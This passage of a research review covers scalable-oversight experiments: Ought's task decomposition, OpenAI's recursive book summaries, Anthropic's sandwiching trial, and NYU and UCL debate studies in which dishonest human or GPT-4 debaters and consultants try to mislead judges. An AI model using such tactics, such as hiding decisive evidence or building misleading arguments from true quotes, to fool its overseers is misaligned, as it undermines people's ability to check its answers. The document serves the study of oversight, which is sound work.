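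The result is weak evidence of how well a practised team could do, because only 25 problems had chains of more than five people, some players could not have solved the puzzles alone, and nobody ran a controlled comparison with solo work. The failures are more informative. In the longest chain, which had 41 players, a mistake in one line of code survived to the end because ten minutes was too short to understand the whole program and find it. One player, commenting on the write-up, recalled spending an entire turn reading a ten-page document. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a step that needed no background, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Finding a bug is hard to hand over as such a step because it often requires knowledge of both the problem and the code.

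### From splitting tasks to splitting judgements

In March 2019, Ought stopped asking people to split tasks and asked them to split the evaluation of answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons:

- If experts or models can already produce good answers, nobody needs to rebuild their skill out of small pieces.
- Checking an answer is often easier than finding one.
- Splitting any interesting task produced an enormous tree of subquestions. Ought could shrink it by letting experts answer whole branches and having an opponent pick the branch where splitting was most likely to fail, but that was already close to evaluating an expert's answer.
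- Examples of people splitting a task show a model what to do, but they don't say how good an imperfect attempt is. An evaluation does, so it can serve as a training reward.

In the new experiments, a judge had to answer a question such as what an album reviewer thinks of the music. The judge could read at most 650 characters, too few to cover the review. Two experts who had read all of it proposed different answers, one honest and one meant to mislead. They could not lie about quotations. The judge could ask up to six questions, and whenever both experts answered one, a new judge decided in the same way which of those two answers was honest. The process ended only when judges chose without asking anything further.

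By October 2019, Ought had not shown that splitting tasks this way worked reliably. Many of the strategies that participants invented suited only music reviews or the exact rules of the game. Even skilled people made careless mistakes, so several people had to do each piece. The trees of subquestions kept growing. In one extreme case, 22 participants worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions, and after more than two months nobody had reached a verdict on the original question.

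Ought solved this by having the two experts agree on a single path through the tree and concede everything else. Debaters also follow a single branch, so Ought's version of amplification was now close to debate. The main remaining difference was that the judge of a debate sees the whole exchange, while each of Ought's judges saw one piece.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought's next experiment, published as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), was smaller and had a clearer measure of success. William Saunders and four colleagues carried out the research. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotes from the review. A second expert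 added quotes intended to undermine each step.

Some judges saw the main claim and its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim and its quotes. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if every step of its argument looked valid. For comparison, other judges saw the claim alone, or the claim with quotes but no subclaims.

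| What the judges had | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotes, split among judges | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. The split arguments stopped nearly all the false claims, which was Ought's priority, but also more than half of the true ones.

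These figures make the method look better than it is, because the researchers chose the rule for combining judgements after seeing the data. Judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe claims even when they were false. The best rule for split arguments therefore counted a step as valid if roughly the most sceptical judge gave it more than a 23% chance. Two other reasonable rules scored 59% and 55%. The experiment also could not show whether split arguments did better than quotes alone, which is the comparison that matters most for amplification.

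One of the mistakes involved a false claim that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and described a film about "slumming brats", so a judge who saw only those words could reasonably imagine teenagers. Ebert meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence was spread across the review, and the second expert could not fit it into a quote of about 200 characters.

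In another case, the claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread abroad despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but not that its politics was the reason. He was in fact pleased by the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges overlooked the gap, and the second expert could not point it out, because no quote can show that something is missing. Barnes and Christiano found the same problem in their physics debates, where dishonest debaters combined true claims into a misleading argument.

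Ought had hoped to move on to deeper arguments and much longer texts. Instead, its later posts cover forecasting and then Elicit, an AI assistant that finds and summarises academic papers. The change fits what Ought had said in 2019, that it would gradually hand its participants' work to machines. Lack of money was probably not the cause, since Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* records a grant of $1,593,333 awarded the month the experiment came out.

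### Iterated decomposition for science questions

By 2023, language models could do many of the small tasks. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought's developers built programs that answer questions about scientific papers by calling a model many times. One program describes the placebo used in a medical trial. Its simplest version finds the most relevant section of the paper and then asks the model what the placebo was. When the answer is wrong, the developer checks a record of every call to see whether the program picked the wrong section or misread the right one, then changes the faulty step, often by splitting it further. For example, the program might first list all the experiments in the paper and then ask about the placebo in each one separately.

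On papers set aside for testing, accuracy was higher than with a simpler program that split the task less. It rose from 25% to 65% on the placebo question, from 53% to 70% on whether patients had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about papers in natural language processing.

These are large gains, but they don't show whether people can supervise work they could not check themselves, because the supervisor was the developer, who always had the correct answer. Most of the improvement came from helping the model cope with long documents. It also remains unclear how to recombine the pieces. Reppert and colleagues cite a finding by Press and colleagues (2022) that a model got the main question wrong about 40% of the time even when it had answered every subquestion correctly.

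### OpenAI's summaries of whole books

OpenAI came closest to putting the whole amplification scheme into practice on a real task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, including Christiano, trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise novels. They call the method a form of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task. A program cuts the book into passages, and the model summarises each one, then summarises groups of those summaries until one summary covers the book.

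People wrote example summaries and chose between pairs of summaries written by the model. They judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, which was either a passage or a set of shorter summaries. Nobody had to read a whole book to train the model. Wu and colleagues estimate that having people do so would have cost more than 50 times as much for each training example.

To test the models, the researchers took 40 popular books published in 2020 and paid two people to read each one, write a summary and rate the other summaries of it on a scale from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and more than 15% received a 5, and human summaries sometimes received these scores too. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. Ratings for whole books were lower than ratings for any of the separate pieces, because mistakes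 at each level carry over to the next.

Some of these mistakes come from splitting itself. Wu and colleagues mention a passage in *Pride and Prejudice* in which a man asks the main character for her hand. Suppose that someone has to find out whether anyone proposes to her in that chapter, and splits the question up:

1. The questioner, who can't read the whole chapter, asks what happens in each passage.
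2. One worker reads about guests arriving and reports that there is a ball.
3. Another worker reads only the passage with the request, and reports that a man has asked for her hand in marriage.
4. The questioner reads both reports and answers that she received a proposal at a ball.

The man wanted a dance. The worker at the third step does not know about the ball. By the fourth step the questioner does know about it, but sees only one interpretation of the ambiguous words instead of the words themselves. Asking what he wanted her hand for would resolve the ambiguity, but nothing in the reports gives the questioner a reason to ask.

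The obvious remedy, giving each worker more background, makes the pieces larger again. OpenAI's program gave the model as many summaries of earlier passages as would fit, and the model still wrote that the man had asked for her hand in marriage. Wu and colleagues worry more about things that no single passage contains. A novel may build up love or resentment through small details, each too minor for a chapter summary, and the book's summary then misses a major theme. In a mystery, a detail may matter only because of something revealed 200 pages later.

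A fixed rule did the splitting, so this project gives no evidence on whether people can split problems well. It does show that people can train a model on pieces of a task without seeing the whole, though Wu and colleagues did not take amplification's last step of training one model to do the entire task at once. Training on the upper levels of the tree was disappointing, since a model trained only on the opening sections of books did about as well as one trained on all levels.

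### People helped by a chat assistant

In Anthropic's 2022 experiment, people decided for themselves how to use a model. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* describes the experiment as a first trial of sandwiching. Samuel Bowman and his colleagues hired ten people through a data-labelling company, five for each of two tasks. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions from a collection called MMLU. The other had five minutes per question to answer hard reading questions from a set called QuALITY. These were based on stories of about 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and 100 different ones without it.

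| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, estimates from other work | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and model together did better than either alone, but the study was very small. The researchers dropped one person from each group for scoring too well alone (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY), so each group's results come from four people. They concede that this makes it harder to detect cases where the model doesn't help. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which would not happen when people supervise a system whose answers nobody can check. Their confidence rose faster than their accuracy. On MMLU, the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 questions and was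 right on 81% of them.

Some participants split the questions without being told to. They found it useful to ask the model for separate facts and definitions before asking the question itself. They also turned each of the four answers into a true-or-false question and cleared the conversation after each one, so that the model had no access to its earlier replies. This resembles consulting several copies of a model, as in amplification. The researchers observed these methods in transcripts and notes, but did not measure whether the people who used them were more accurate.

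### A university trial with programmers

The clearest university trial of task splitting with people is *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), from Tsinghua University and the University of California, Berkeley. Its 30 participants were programmers, mostly college students, who worked for 177 hours in total. Eleven were experts, including six medallists from national or international programming olympiads. The other 19 could solve medium-level practice problems but hardly any difficult ones.

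Participants had to repair faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for 30 competition problems. In one condition they received the original program. In another, GPT-4 had first reorganised it into smaller functions, each with a description of its subtask. The reorganised program had to give the same outputs on the test cases, so it normally contained the same errors.

Non-experts fully repaired 19 of the 30 split programs (63.3%) and 9 of the 30 originals (30.0%). Splitting raised the experts' rate from 56.7% to 90%. It also cut the time non-experts needed to reach an average of 68% of test cases passed from 40 minutes to 12. Splitting helped a lot on the hard problems but little on the easy ones.

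GPT-4 had learned how to split programs from the participants' experience. In an earlier round, people repaired several versions of the same program, each split differently, and explained what had helped or got in the way. Wen and colleagues scored each version by how quickly and completely people could repair it, then showed GPT-4 five pairs of better and worse versions with the explanations. The resulting splits helped people more than those made by a mechanical rule that put every loop and condition in its own function.

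In one case, GPT-4 put two special conditions into separate functions, and people quickly noticed that a third condition was missing. Ought's judges had failed to spot missing evidence, but each of them saw only one step, while Wen's programmers could look at any part of the program. The trial is good evidence that a well-divided piece of work is easier for one person to check, but it does not show that people could check it if each of them saw only a part. Wen and colleagues also did not test programs with the kind of subtle errors that people tend to overlook, and their non-experts were still fairly skilled.

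The researchers also compared how well people and models recognise a helpful split. They showed people two ways of splitting a program and asked which would be more useful for repairing it, without having them do the repair. People picked the better one 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. GPT-4, after seeing examples, picked it 78.1% of the time. Amplification relies on a person to choose the splits, but people here could not tell good splits from bad by looking. The test covered only programs, and it only asked for a choice between splits that a model had already made.

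### Why debate had more trials with people

Universities seem to have run more trials with people on debate than on amplification. New York University, University College London and the University of Buenos Aires ran experiments on debate or closely related methods. The trial by Wen and colleagues tests only one part of amplification, since the model splits the task and the person does the work. Another study with participants, by Xie and colleagues (2022), found that people are better at telling when a model is right if they can ask it subquestions. This is not a full count, because research on crowdsourcing, teaching and programming also studies how people divide up tasks, often without mentioning amplification.

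Ought's experience supports one explanation, that amplification takes more work to test with people than debate does. Two debaters and a judge can finish a debate in one sitting, and researchers can take the questions from an existing dataset. Ought needed special software, dozens of people and a group that stayed together long enough to learn how to split questions, and even then some of its trees never finished. As Ought tried to make the trees manageable, its work moved closer to debate.

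The other likely explanation is that language models took over the splitting. A review of the field by Reppert and colleagues lists 35 works, 25 of which introduce new ways to split tasks, nearly all for language models to carry out. The review describes only one of the works, by Xie and colleagues, as a study with human participants. Once a model could both split a task and do the pieces, researchers who wanted better answers no longer had to recruit people for either job.

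## New York University: human debaters and reading-comprehension questions, 2022 and 2023

Samuel Bowman's group at New York University (NYU) published three experiments on debate with human judges, two in 2022 and one in 2023. All three used questions from QuALITY, the dataset of long stories that Anthropic also used in its trial with a chat assistant. In the 2022 experiments, reading arguments for both answers did not make judges more accurate. In the 2023 experiment, judges who heard two debaters answered correctly more often than judges who questioned a single adviser.

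Bowman, who by 2023 also worked at Anthropic, explained the plan when he shared the first results online. The group would use reading time as a substitute for expertise. Someone who has spent about 20 minutes reading a story can answer hard questions about it, while someone who hasn't usually can't. The group wanted to get reliable answers from people who hadn't read the story. This design makes experts and novices easy to produce, since anyone becomes a novice again with each new story.

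People wrote the arguments because language models in 2022 handled long texts poorly. Bowman expected skilled, well-rewarded writers to show more clearly whether the approach could work, because a weak model could not then explain a failure to help the judges.

### One argument for each answer

For the first experiment, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers through the freelancing website Upwork. The writers read each story in full, and for every question they argued for one of two answers without knowing which was correct. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and had to come with one to three quotations from the story. When a judge picked the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, because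 wrong answers are harder to defend. The writers produced 2,944 arguments about 112 stories.

One question asks what clearly showed the humility of a space pilot named Si Pond. The correct answer is that he didn't expect the people in a fashionable bar to treat him as a celebrity. The wrong answer is his quaint behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted lines showing that Pond didn't share other people's standards of living and would have preferred something more tangible than a watch. The quotations are genuine, but they show that Pond didn't care about luxury, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for humility.

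The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked before starting a 90-second timer, which opened the whole story. Some judges had only the story, some also had the writers' quotations, and some had the story, the quotations and the arguments. Clicking on a quotation took the judge to its place in the story. Three people judged each question, and each learned immediately whether they were right.

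Parrish and colleagues had picked each wrong answer either because people skimming the story had often chosen it or because people who had read the whole story had rated it the most tempting. They report percentages separately for each group of questions.

| How the researchers picked the wrong answer | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skimmers chose it and full readers rated it most tempting | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
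| Skimmers chose it | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Full readers rated it most tempting | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

The quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Judges who also had the arguments scored 2 to 5 points lower than judges who had only the quotations, and Parrish and colleagues concluded that the arguments had no clear effect.

The 90-second limit probably wasn't the main reason the arguments didn't help judges. Judges with arguments typically finished in 57 seconds, and accuracy barely changed in a pilot with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them after finding them misleading. Judges who ignored the arguments were about as accurate as those who used them.

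Judges were 1.2 percentage points more likely to pick an answer for every ten extra words in its argument, and 4.2 points more likely for every extra quotation. Arguments for correct and wrong answers were about equally long, so length did not indicate which answer was correct.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because the writers worked independently. Nobody told the judge, as an opponent in a real debate would have, that Pond's opinion of gold watches had little to do with humility.

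Beth Barnes, who had run OpenAI's physics debates, had also tried debates about a short story and concluded that they would not work reliably. When the question is whether a text implies something, debaters often don't know what in the text made them believe it, so they can't show the judge. The evidence may also be spread over many weak quotations, and the honest debater then has to estimate how much they prove together. She guessed, though, that the NYU experiment had failed because the debates were too short. Bowman called the result a very slight reason to think debate is hard to use in practice. The group's next step was to let the writers respond to each other.

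### Adding a reply

For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), a new group of freelance writers wrote a counter-argument to each existing argument. In one story, a ship run by a machine has captured its passengers, and the question is what the ship's main concern is. The correct answer is to deliver the passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer countering the wrong answer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters and that the masters want to study the passengers. The writer countering the correct answer called it deceptive and said that the masters are probably bounty hunters, "from context clues".

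The researchers also chose their judges more carefully. They hired 32 freelancers from 144 applicants, gave them a trial round and kept the 16 who did best. Judges again had the story open and could take up to five minutes for each judgment. They answered once after the opening arguments and again after the replies. They could also abstain, and the bonuses made this the best choice for anyone less than 60% sure. In a later round, the researchers raised that threshold to 75%. For comparison, the same judges answered other questions with the story and the quotations but no arguments.

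| After the replies | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% threshold, quotations only | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% threshold, with arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% threshold, quotations only | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% threshold, with arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Again, the arguments did not help. Excluding abstentions, judges at the 60% threshold were right 78% of the time with arguments and 81% without. At the 75% threshold, they were right 83% of the time either way. None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant. At the lower threshold, judges who had read arguments were more often both confident and wrong.

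Weak writing doesn't seem to be the explanation. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and replies from 1 to 10, and the averages were all above 7. Between 85% and 90% of the replies clearly answered the argument they were meant to attack. The researchers noticed that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, are matters of interpretation. Both answers to such a question can be partly right, and a writer has no decisive fact to quote.

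Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate is not a helpful format for questions of this kind. Bowman wrote that the group was still broadly optimistic about debate, "but not on this task" and not with such tight limits on time and discussion. He expected to look for other settings. But the group's first positive result came from QuALITY, after the researchers had removed those limits.

### Live debates with a judge who can't read the story

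In the 2023 experiment, Michael and colleagues had 19 people serve as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on NYU's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. They worked from February to August 2023. A participant who had read one story could judge a question about another, but nobody judged more than one question about the same story.

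The researchers used only questions that most skimmers had got wrong and all full readers had got right, and that required more than a sentence or two of context. The stories were science fiction, so general knowledge was almost no help. In 91% of the debates, the judge's first estimate was between 45% and 55%. A debate went as follows:

1. The judge reads the question and the two answers, and says how likely each one is.
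2. Both debaters write an opening statement of up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be quotations. Neither sees the other's statement first. The website highlights the quotations so that the judge knows they are genuine.
3. The judge updates the probabilities, asks questions and decides whether to continue.
4. The debaters reply in turn. The judge sees their replies only when both are ready, because the lying debater often takes longer.
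5. The judge continues asking for rounds until satisfied, and the last probabilities are the verdict.

The judge's score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says 50% and asks for no more rounds scores −1. A judge who asks for two more rounds and then says 90% scores about −0.25 if right and −3.4 if wrong. Judges do best on average by reporting the probability they really believe. The score penalises extra rounds because an endless debate would eventually reveal the whole story. Judges received the same hourly pay whatever they scored, but the researchers ranked them by average score and asked them to maximise it.

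In the consultancies, the adviser had twice as much space per round as each debater. Bowman explained the choice of comparison in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk he gave in late 2023. In his view, debate protects judges because they should accept an answer only after seeing fully satisfactory evidence for it, and because an opponent attacks every claim. A judge can also demand evidence from a single adviser, so comparing debate with consultancy shows what the opponent adds.

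Michael and colleagues publish transcripts of a debate and a consultancy on the same question, which they chose to illustrate the difference between the two. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer is that he wanted to use them as scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

In the debate, the honest debater quoted a report that two Cuban agents, arrested with a cache of arms, claimed "a fat little Russian" had framed them. The other debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge moved to 70% for the wrong answer and asked whether the fat little Russian was really Pashkov. The honest debater quoted Pashkov describing himself as short and fat, and the judge moved to 60% for the correct answer. The honest debater then showed that Pashkov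 had left an invoice stolen from the Cubans in a car, where guards later found it. All of this happened after the conversation about the disturbance, and the other debater had disputed none of it. The judge ended the debate at 99% for the correct answer.

In the consultancy, the adviser defended the wrong answer with the same remark about a disturbance. The remark is genuine, but there was no opposing debater to mention the invoice, and the judge got the question wrong.

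### What the judges got right and wrong

The researchers collected 413 sessions, including some in which GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or consultant. All the judges were people.

| | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
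| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

With human experts, debate beat consultancy by 10 points (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues estimated from the debaters' ratings that accuracy could reach at most about 92.5%, because the debaters thought some of the official answers were debatable or wrong.

Human debates were also 68% as long as human consultancies and used 61% as much quoted text. On average, judges saw 3.5% of the story in a debate and 5.8% in a consultancy, so in both settings they relied mostly on what the experts told them. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants quote more because judges have little reason to believe their claims without evidence, while a claim that an opponent can't refute gains some credibility.

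The scores are less encouraging than the accuracy figures. A judge who said 50% and stopped immediately would have scored −1, better than the average judge in every setting except human debate. Michael and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for extra rounds, but that penalty is at most 0.2 points in a four-round session. Confident mistakes lowered scores more. A judge who was right 74% of the time and always said 74% would average −0.83 before the penalty, while the judges of human consultancies averaged −1.24 after it. Debate judges' stated confidence was closer to their actual accuracy, but they were still right only 88% of the time when they claimed to be at least 95% sure.

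Bowman was worried by the judges' confident mistakes. In his talk, he said that they confidently picked the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions, even though the students had come in for several hours a week over several months and discussed at length how to judge carefully. In his slides, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023), he wrote that there might be few easy ways left to raise accuracy on QuALITY.

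Debate showed no benefit over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. Consultancy scored 2 points higher, but the difference was not significant. GPT-4 was a poor debater. New quotations filled only about a quarter of the space it was allowed for quoting, and 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. Judges also rated it much worse than people at responding to its opponent.

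Judges were right 60% of the time when a dishonest human consultant defended the wrong answer, but 87% of the time when GPT-4 did. When GPT-4 defended the correct answer, they were right only 74% of the time. Judges could infer the correct answer when GPT-4 lied obviously, but were left in doubt when it argued badly for the correct answer. Participants learned to exploit its poor lying by asking it to summarize the whole story, which sometimes gave away the correct answer.

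Michael and colleagues read the four accuracy figures as a trend. When more skilled human experts took GPT-4's place, accuracy was higher in debate (84% versus 78%) and lower in consultancy (74% versus 80%). The trend matters because a method for supervising AI systems should get better, or at least not worse, as those systems become more persuasive. It is plausible, but these data can't establish it, because neither change is statistically significant and GPT-4 differed from the human experts in more than skill. As the researchers acknowledge, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be helpful and honest.

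### Whose mistakes they were

The researchers reviewed every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and tagged what had gone wrong. One session could have several tags.

| What went wrong | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| The judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | 52% | not applicable |
| The honest expert failed to use important evidence | 20% | 46% |
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest expert | 20% | 38% |
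| The dishonest expert played on a false intuition of the judge | 24% | 29% |
| The judge stopped after a single round | 8% | 25% |
| The honest expert didn't respond to the opponent | 0% | 21% |
| The question was faulty | 4% | 13% |
| The judge stopped right after switching answers | 4% | 8% |

Michael and colleagues conclude that debate has more room to improve than consultancy. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater missed useful evidence that a better debater would find. In a third of them, the judge stopped after one round or right after switching answers, which a rule requiring one more round would prevent. In 52% of the failed consultancies, a dishonest adviser hid the evidence that would have decided the question. More skilled advisers would hide such evidence better, and longer texts would give them more places to hide it.

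The argument is good for consultancy, where no opponent can bring up what the adviser leaves out. It is weaker for debate because, as the researchers concede, a more skilled honest debater will face a more skilled liar. The researchers also couldn't tell how often honest debaters won because the liar had missed a better strategy. To find out, they would have had to invent that strategy themselves and guess whether it would have fooled the judge.

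The percentages also come from small samples of 24 failed debates and 25 failed consultancies, so the 46% is 11 debates and the 52% is 13 consultancies. The researchers assigned the tags themselves, and six of them had taken part as debaters and judges.

Obfuscated arguments, which had stopped OpenAI's physics debates, were not a significant problem. This is unsurprising, since a debater can usually settle a dispute about a story by quoting the relevant passage.

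Under the 2018 proposal, judges were to rule against any debater caught lying. Michael and colleagues dropped this rule because honest debaters sometimes misread the story, and asked judges instead to find the answer the question's author had marked as correct. Judges still usually turned against a debater caught in an obvious lie. In at least one debate, the honest debater lied on purpose, believing it would help.

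### From no benefit to a benefit

The 2023 experiment differed from both earlier ones in nearly every respect.

| | One argument each, 2022 | Argument and reply, 2022 | Live debate, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who argued | 14 freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly student debaters |
| Who judged | 194 online workers | 16 selected freelancers | The same people who debated |
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | Up to 5 minutes | Quotations only |
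| Length | One statement per side | Two statements per side | Until the judge stops |
| Judge can ask questions | No | No | Yes |
| Compared with | The story, with or without quotations | The story with quotations | One adviser, wrong half the time |

Michael and colleagues point to three of these changes. The debates had no fixed length, so a debater who lied always risked a further reply. Judges could ask about whatever confused them. They also couldn't read the story, so they had to rely on the debaters, whereas the judges in 2022 may have learned more from skimming it than from the arguments.

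Nobody has tested these changes one at a time, but the NYU papers contain some evidence on each. The pilots for the 2023 experiment included debates in which the judge couldn't speak. These tended to confuse everyone and often ended too early, because the honest debater overestimated how clear the case was. Open-ended length probably helped too, since a quarter of the failed debates had stopped after one round. In 2022, one written reply was not enough, even with selected judges who had five minutes, though those judges couldn't ask for another.

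Hiding the story lowered the accuracy that judges could reach without debate. In the first 2022 experiment, judges with 90 seconds to skim the story and no help scored between 62% and 70%, so the arguments had to add to what judges could find on their own. A judge who can't see the story starts at about 50%.

The list leaves out what may be the most important change, the comparison being tested. The 2022 experiments tested whether arguments help a judge who already has well-chosen quotations, while the 2023 experiment tested whether two opposed experts are better than one who lies half the time. A judge could do better with two experts than with one and still do no better than with quotations alone. The 2023 experiment had no condition with only quotations, and the 2022 experiments had no consultancy, so we don't know how either year's debates would have done in the other year's comparison.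 The 2023 result therefore does not overturn the earlier ones.

The 2023 experiment also had no unaided judges. Khan, Hughes and colleagues later tested language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* and measured 60% accuracy for people without help. This suggests that unaided judges can do somewhat better than the 50% expected by chance on such questions. The 84% accuracy in the NYU debates is a large gain over either figure.

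### The dispute over the size of the effect

The NYU paper provoked an argument on an online forum for AI safety, under a post by habryka (2023), in *Debate helps supervise human experts [Paper]*. One commenter found it hard to see why 84% against 74% should be "promising", and suspected that the authors would have presented any result as good news for debate because academic publishing rewards positive results. The experiment had four settings, and only one comparison was significant, and only barely. The commenter called the paper "a de-facto negative result", but had not checked whether the authors had corrected for running several comparisons. The commenter did not believe in debate, but had expected a larger effect and was glad that somebody had run the study.

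Julian Michael, the lead author, replied that he and his co-authors regarded the result as positive and would have said so if they thought otherwise. He added that the group had already reported, in the titles of two papers, that debate doesn't help. This answers the charge of bias fairly well, since a group that wanted only good news for debate would be unlikely to have published those papers.

Michael explained that the team had planned to rely on the statistical comparison of human debate with human consultancy, since they expected their results to diverge as debaters became more skilled. They had not corrected for multiple comparisons, and he wished they had more data. Each debate took about two hours of people's time, not counting the work of training and motivating them.

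The critic was right that the evidence is thin. The percentages come from 130 correct verdicts in 154 debates and 71 in 96 consultancies, which are compatible with a true difference of anywhere from about zero to 21 percentage points. One more wrong verdict in the debates would have raised the p-value to about 0.06. The researchers' further analysis, which allowed for differences between individual judges, gave a p-value of 0.0487. Halving the uncertainty would take roughly four times as many sessions.

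The order of data collection raises another doubt. The researchers began the debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy comparison only in June. When regular feedback sessions started, participants were already experienced at judging human debates but still learning how to question consultants. They shared tactics, such as asking for the lines around a quotation or for random passages from parts of the story the consultant had avoided. Some of the 10-point gap may therefore reflect practice, although it is impossible to tell how much.

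A second author defended the result by noting that the best judges, he and Michael, had judged 36 human debates between them and got every one right. He guessed that more careful judging could raise accuracy in debates to at least 90%, close to the limit set by faulty questions. He didn't expect the same gain in consultancies, where judges often erred because the adviser had outmanoeuvred them.

This is a reasonable point about what debate can do at its best, but weak evidence about ordinary judges. The two judges with perfect records had helped to design the experiment and knew the protocol better than anyone. Their accuracy in debates also doesn't show, by itself, that careful judges gain more from hearing an opponent than from questioning a consultant. Michael noted that the two did comparatively worse in the other settings, which gives that claim some support, but he warned that the numbers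 were small. The other judges were right in 94 of 118 human debates, or about 80%.

In the discussion, habryka also asked how dishonest consultants could fool judges only 40% of the time, when a consultant who said nothing would leave the judge guessing and so succeed half the time. Michael explained that the judge knows which answer the consultant is defending. A consultant who refuses to answer questions looks dishonest, and the judge can pick the other answer. Lying is therefore harder in consultancy than it first appears, which makes consultancy a stronger baseline for debate.

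Michael's other explanation for the modest gain was that the experts' only advantage over the judge was having read one story, which takes about half an hour. He expected debate to help more when experts know much more than the judge. That is plausible, but the experiment can't test it. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a 2024 talk, he still presented the result as evidence for using debate on hard tasks once models argue well enough, with the caveat that it came from a single kind of question. Bowman had named another limit of QuALITY, which is that in a long enough debate the debaters end up quoting the entire story and the judge can read it. The NYU group then moved to questions where the judge lacks a skill instead of a text. *NYU Code Debates Update Postmortem* describes its debates about computer code with judges who can't program.

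## University College London: language models as debaters, people as judges, 2024

In the New York experiment, GPT-4 argued poorly, and judges did no better with two GPT-4 debaters than with one GPT-4 consultant. Akbir Khan of University College London (UCL) led a study, with co-authors at Anthropic and elsewhere, of what happens when model debaters improve. They used existing language models to create 20 debaters of widely different skill, and had both models and people judge debates about QuALITY stories. Judges picked the right answer more often when the debaters were more persuasive. The study won a Best Paper award at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

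### How a debate ran

Like the New York group in 2023, the researchers used science fiction stories and kept only questions that most skimmers had got wrong and all full readers had got right. The judge chose between the correct answer and the wrong answer that readers had rated most tempting. A debate had three rounds:

1. Both debaters read the story, and each receives one answer to defend. Their instructions are otherwise the same.
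2. Each plans its argument in a private scratchpad, then writes an opening statement without seeing the other's.
3. In the second round, each attacks the other's opening statement.
4. In the third round, each responds to the other's attack.
5. The judge, who hasn't seen the story, says how likely each answer is.

Each statement could be up to 150 words long, so a debate had at most 900 words. A consultant also had three turns, of up to 300 words each, so judges had the same amount to read under both methods. As in New York, the consultant defended the wrong answer about half the time.

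Khan and colleagues ran each method in two versions. In the interactive version, a person could question the debaters or the consultant between rounds. In the static version, the person only read a finished transcript and gave a verdict. For static consultancy, OpenAI's model GPT-4 Turbo asked the questions instead.

### Checking the quotations

A debater who wanted to quote the story put the words between special markers. A program then searched the story for exactly those words, ignoring capitalization and punctuation, and labelled the quotation as verified if it found them. Human judges saw verified quotations in green and all others in yellow, and were told to trust only the verified ones.

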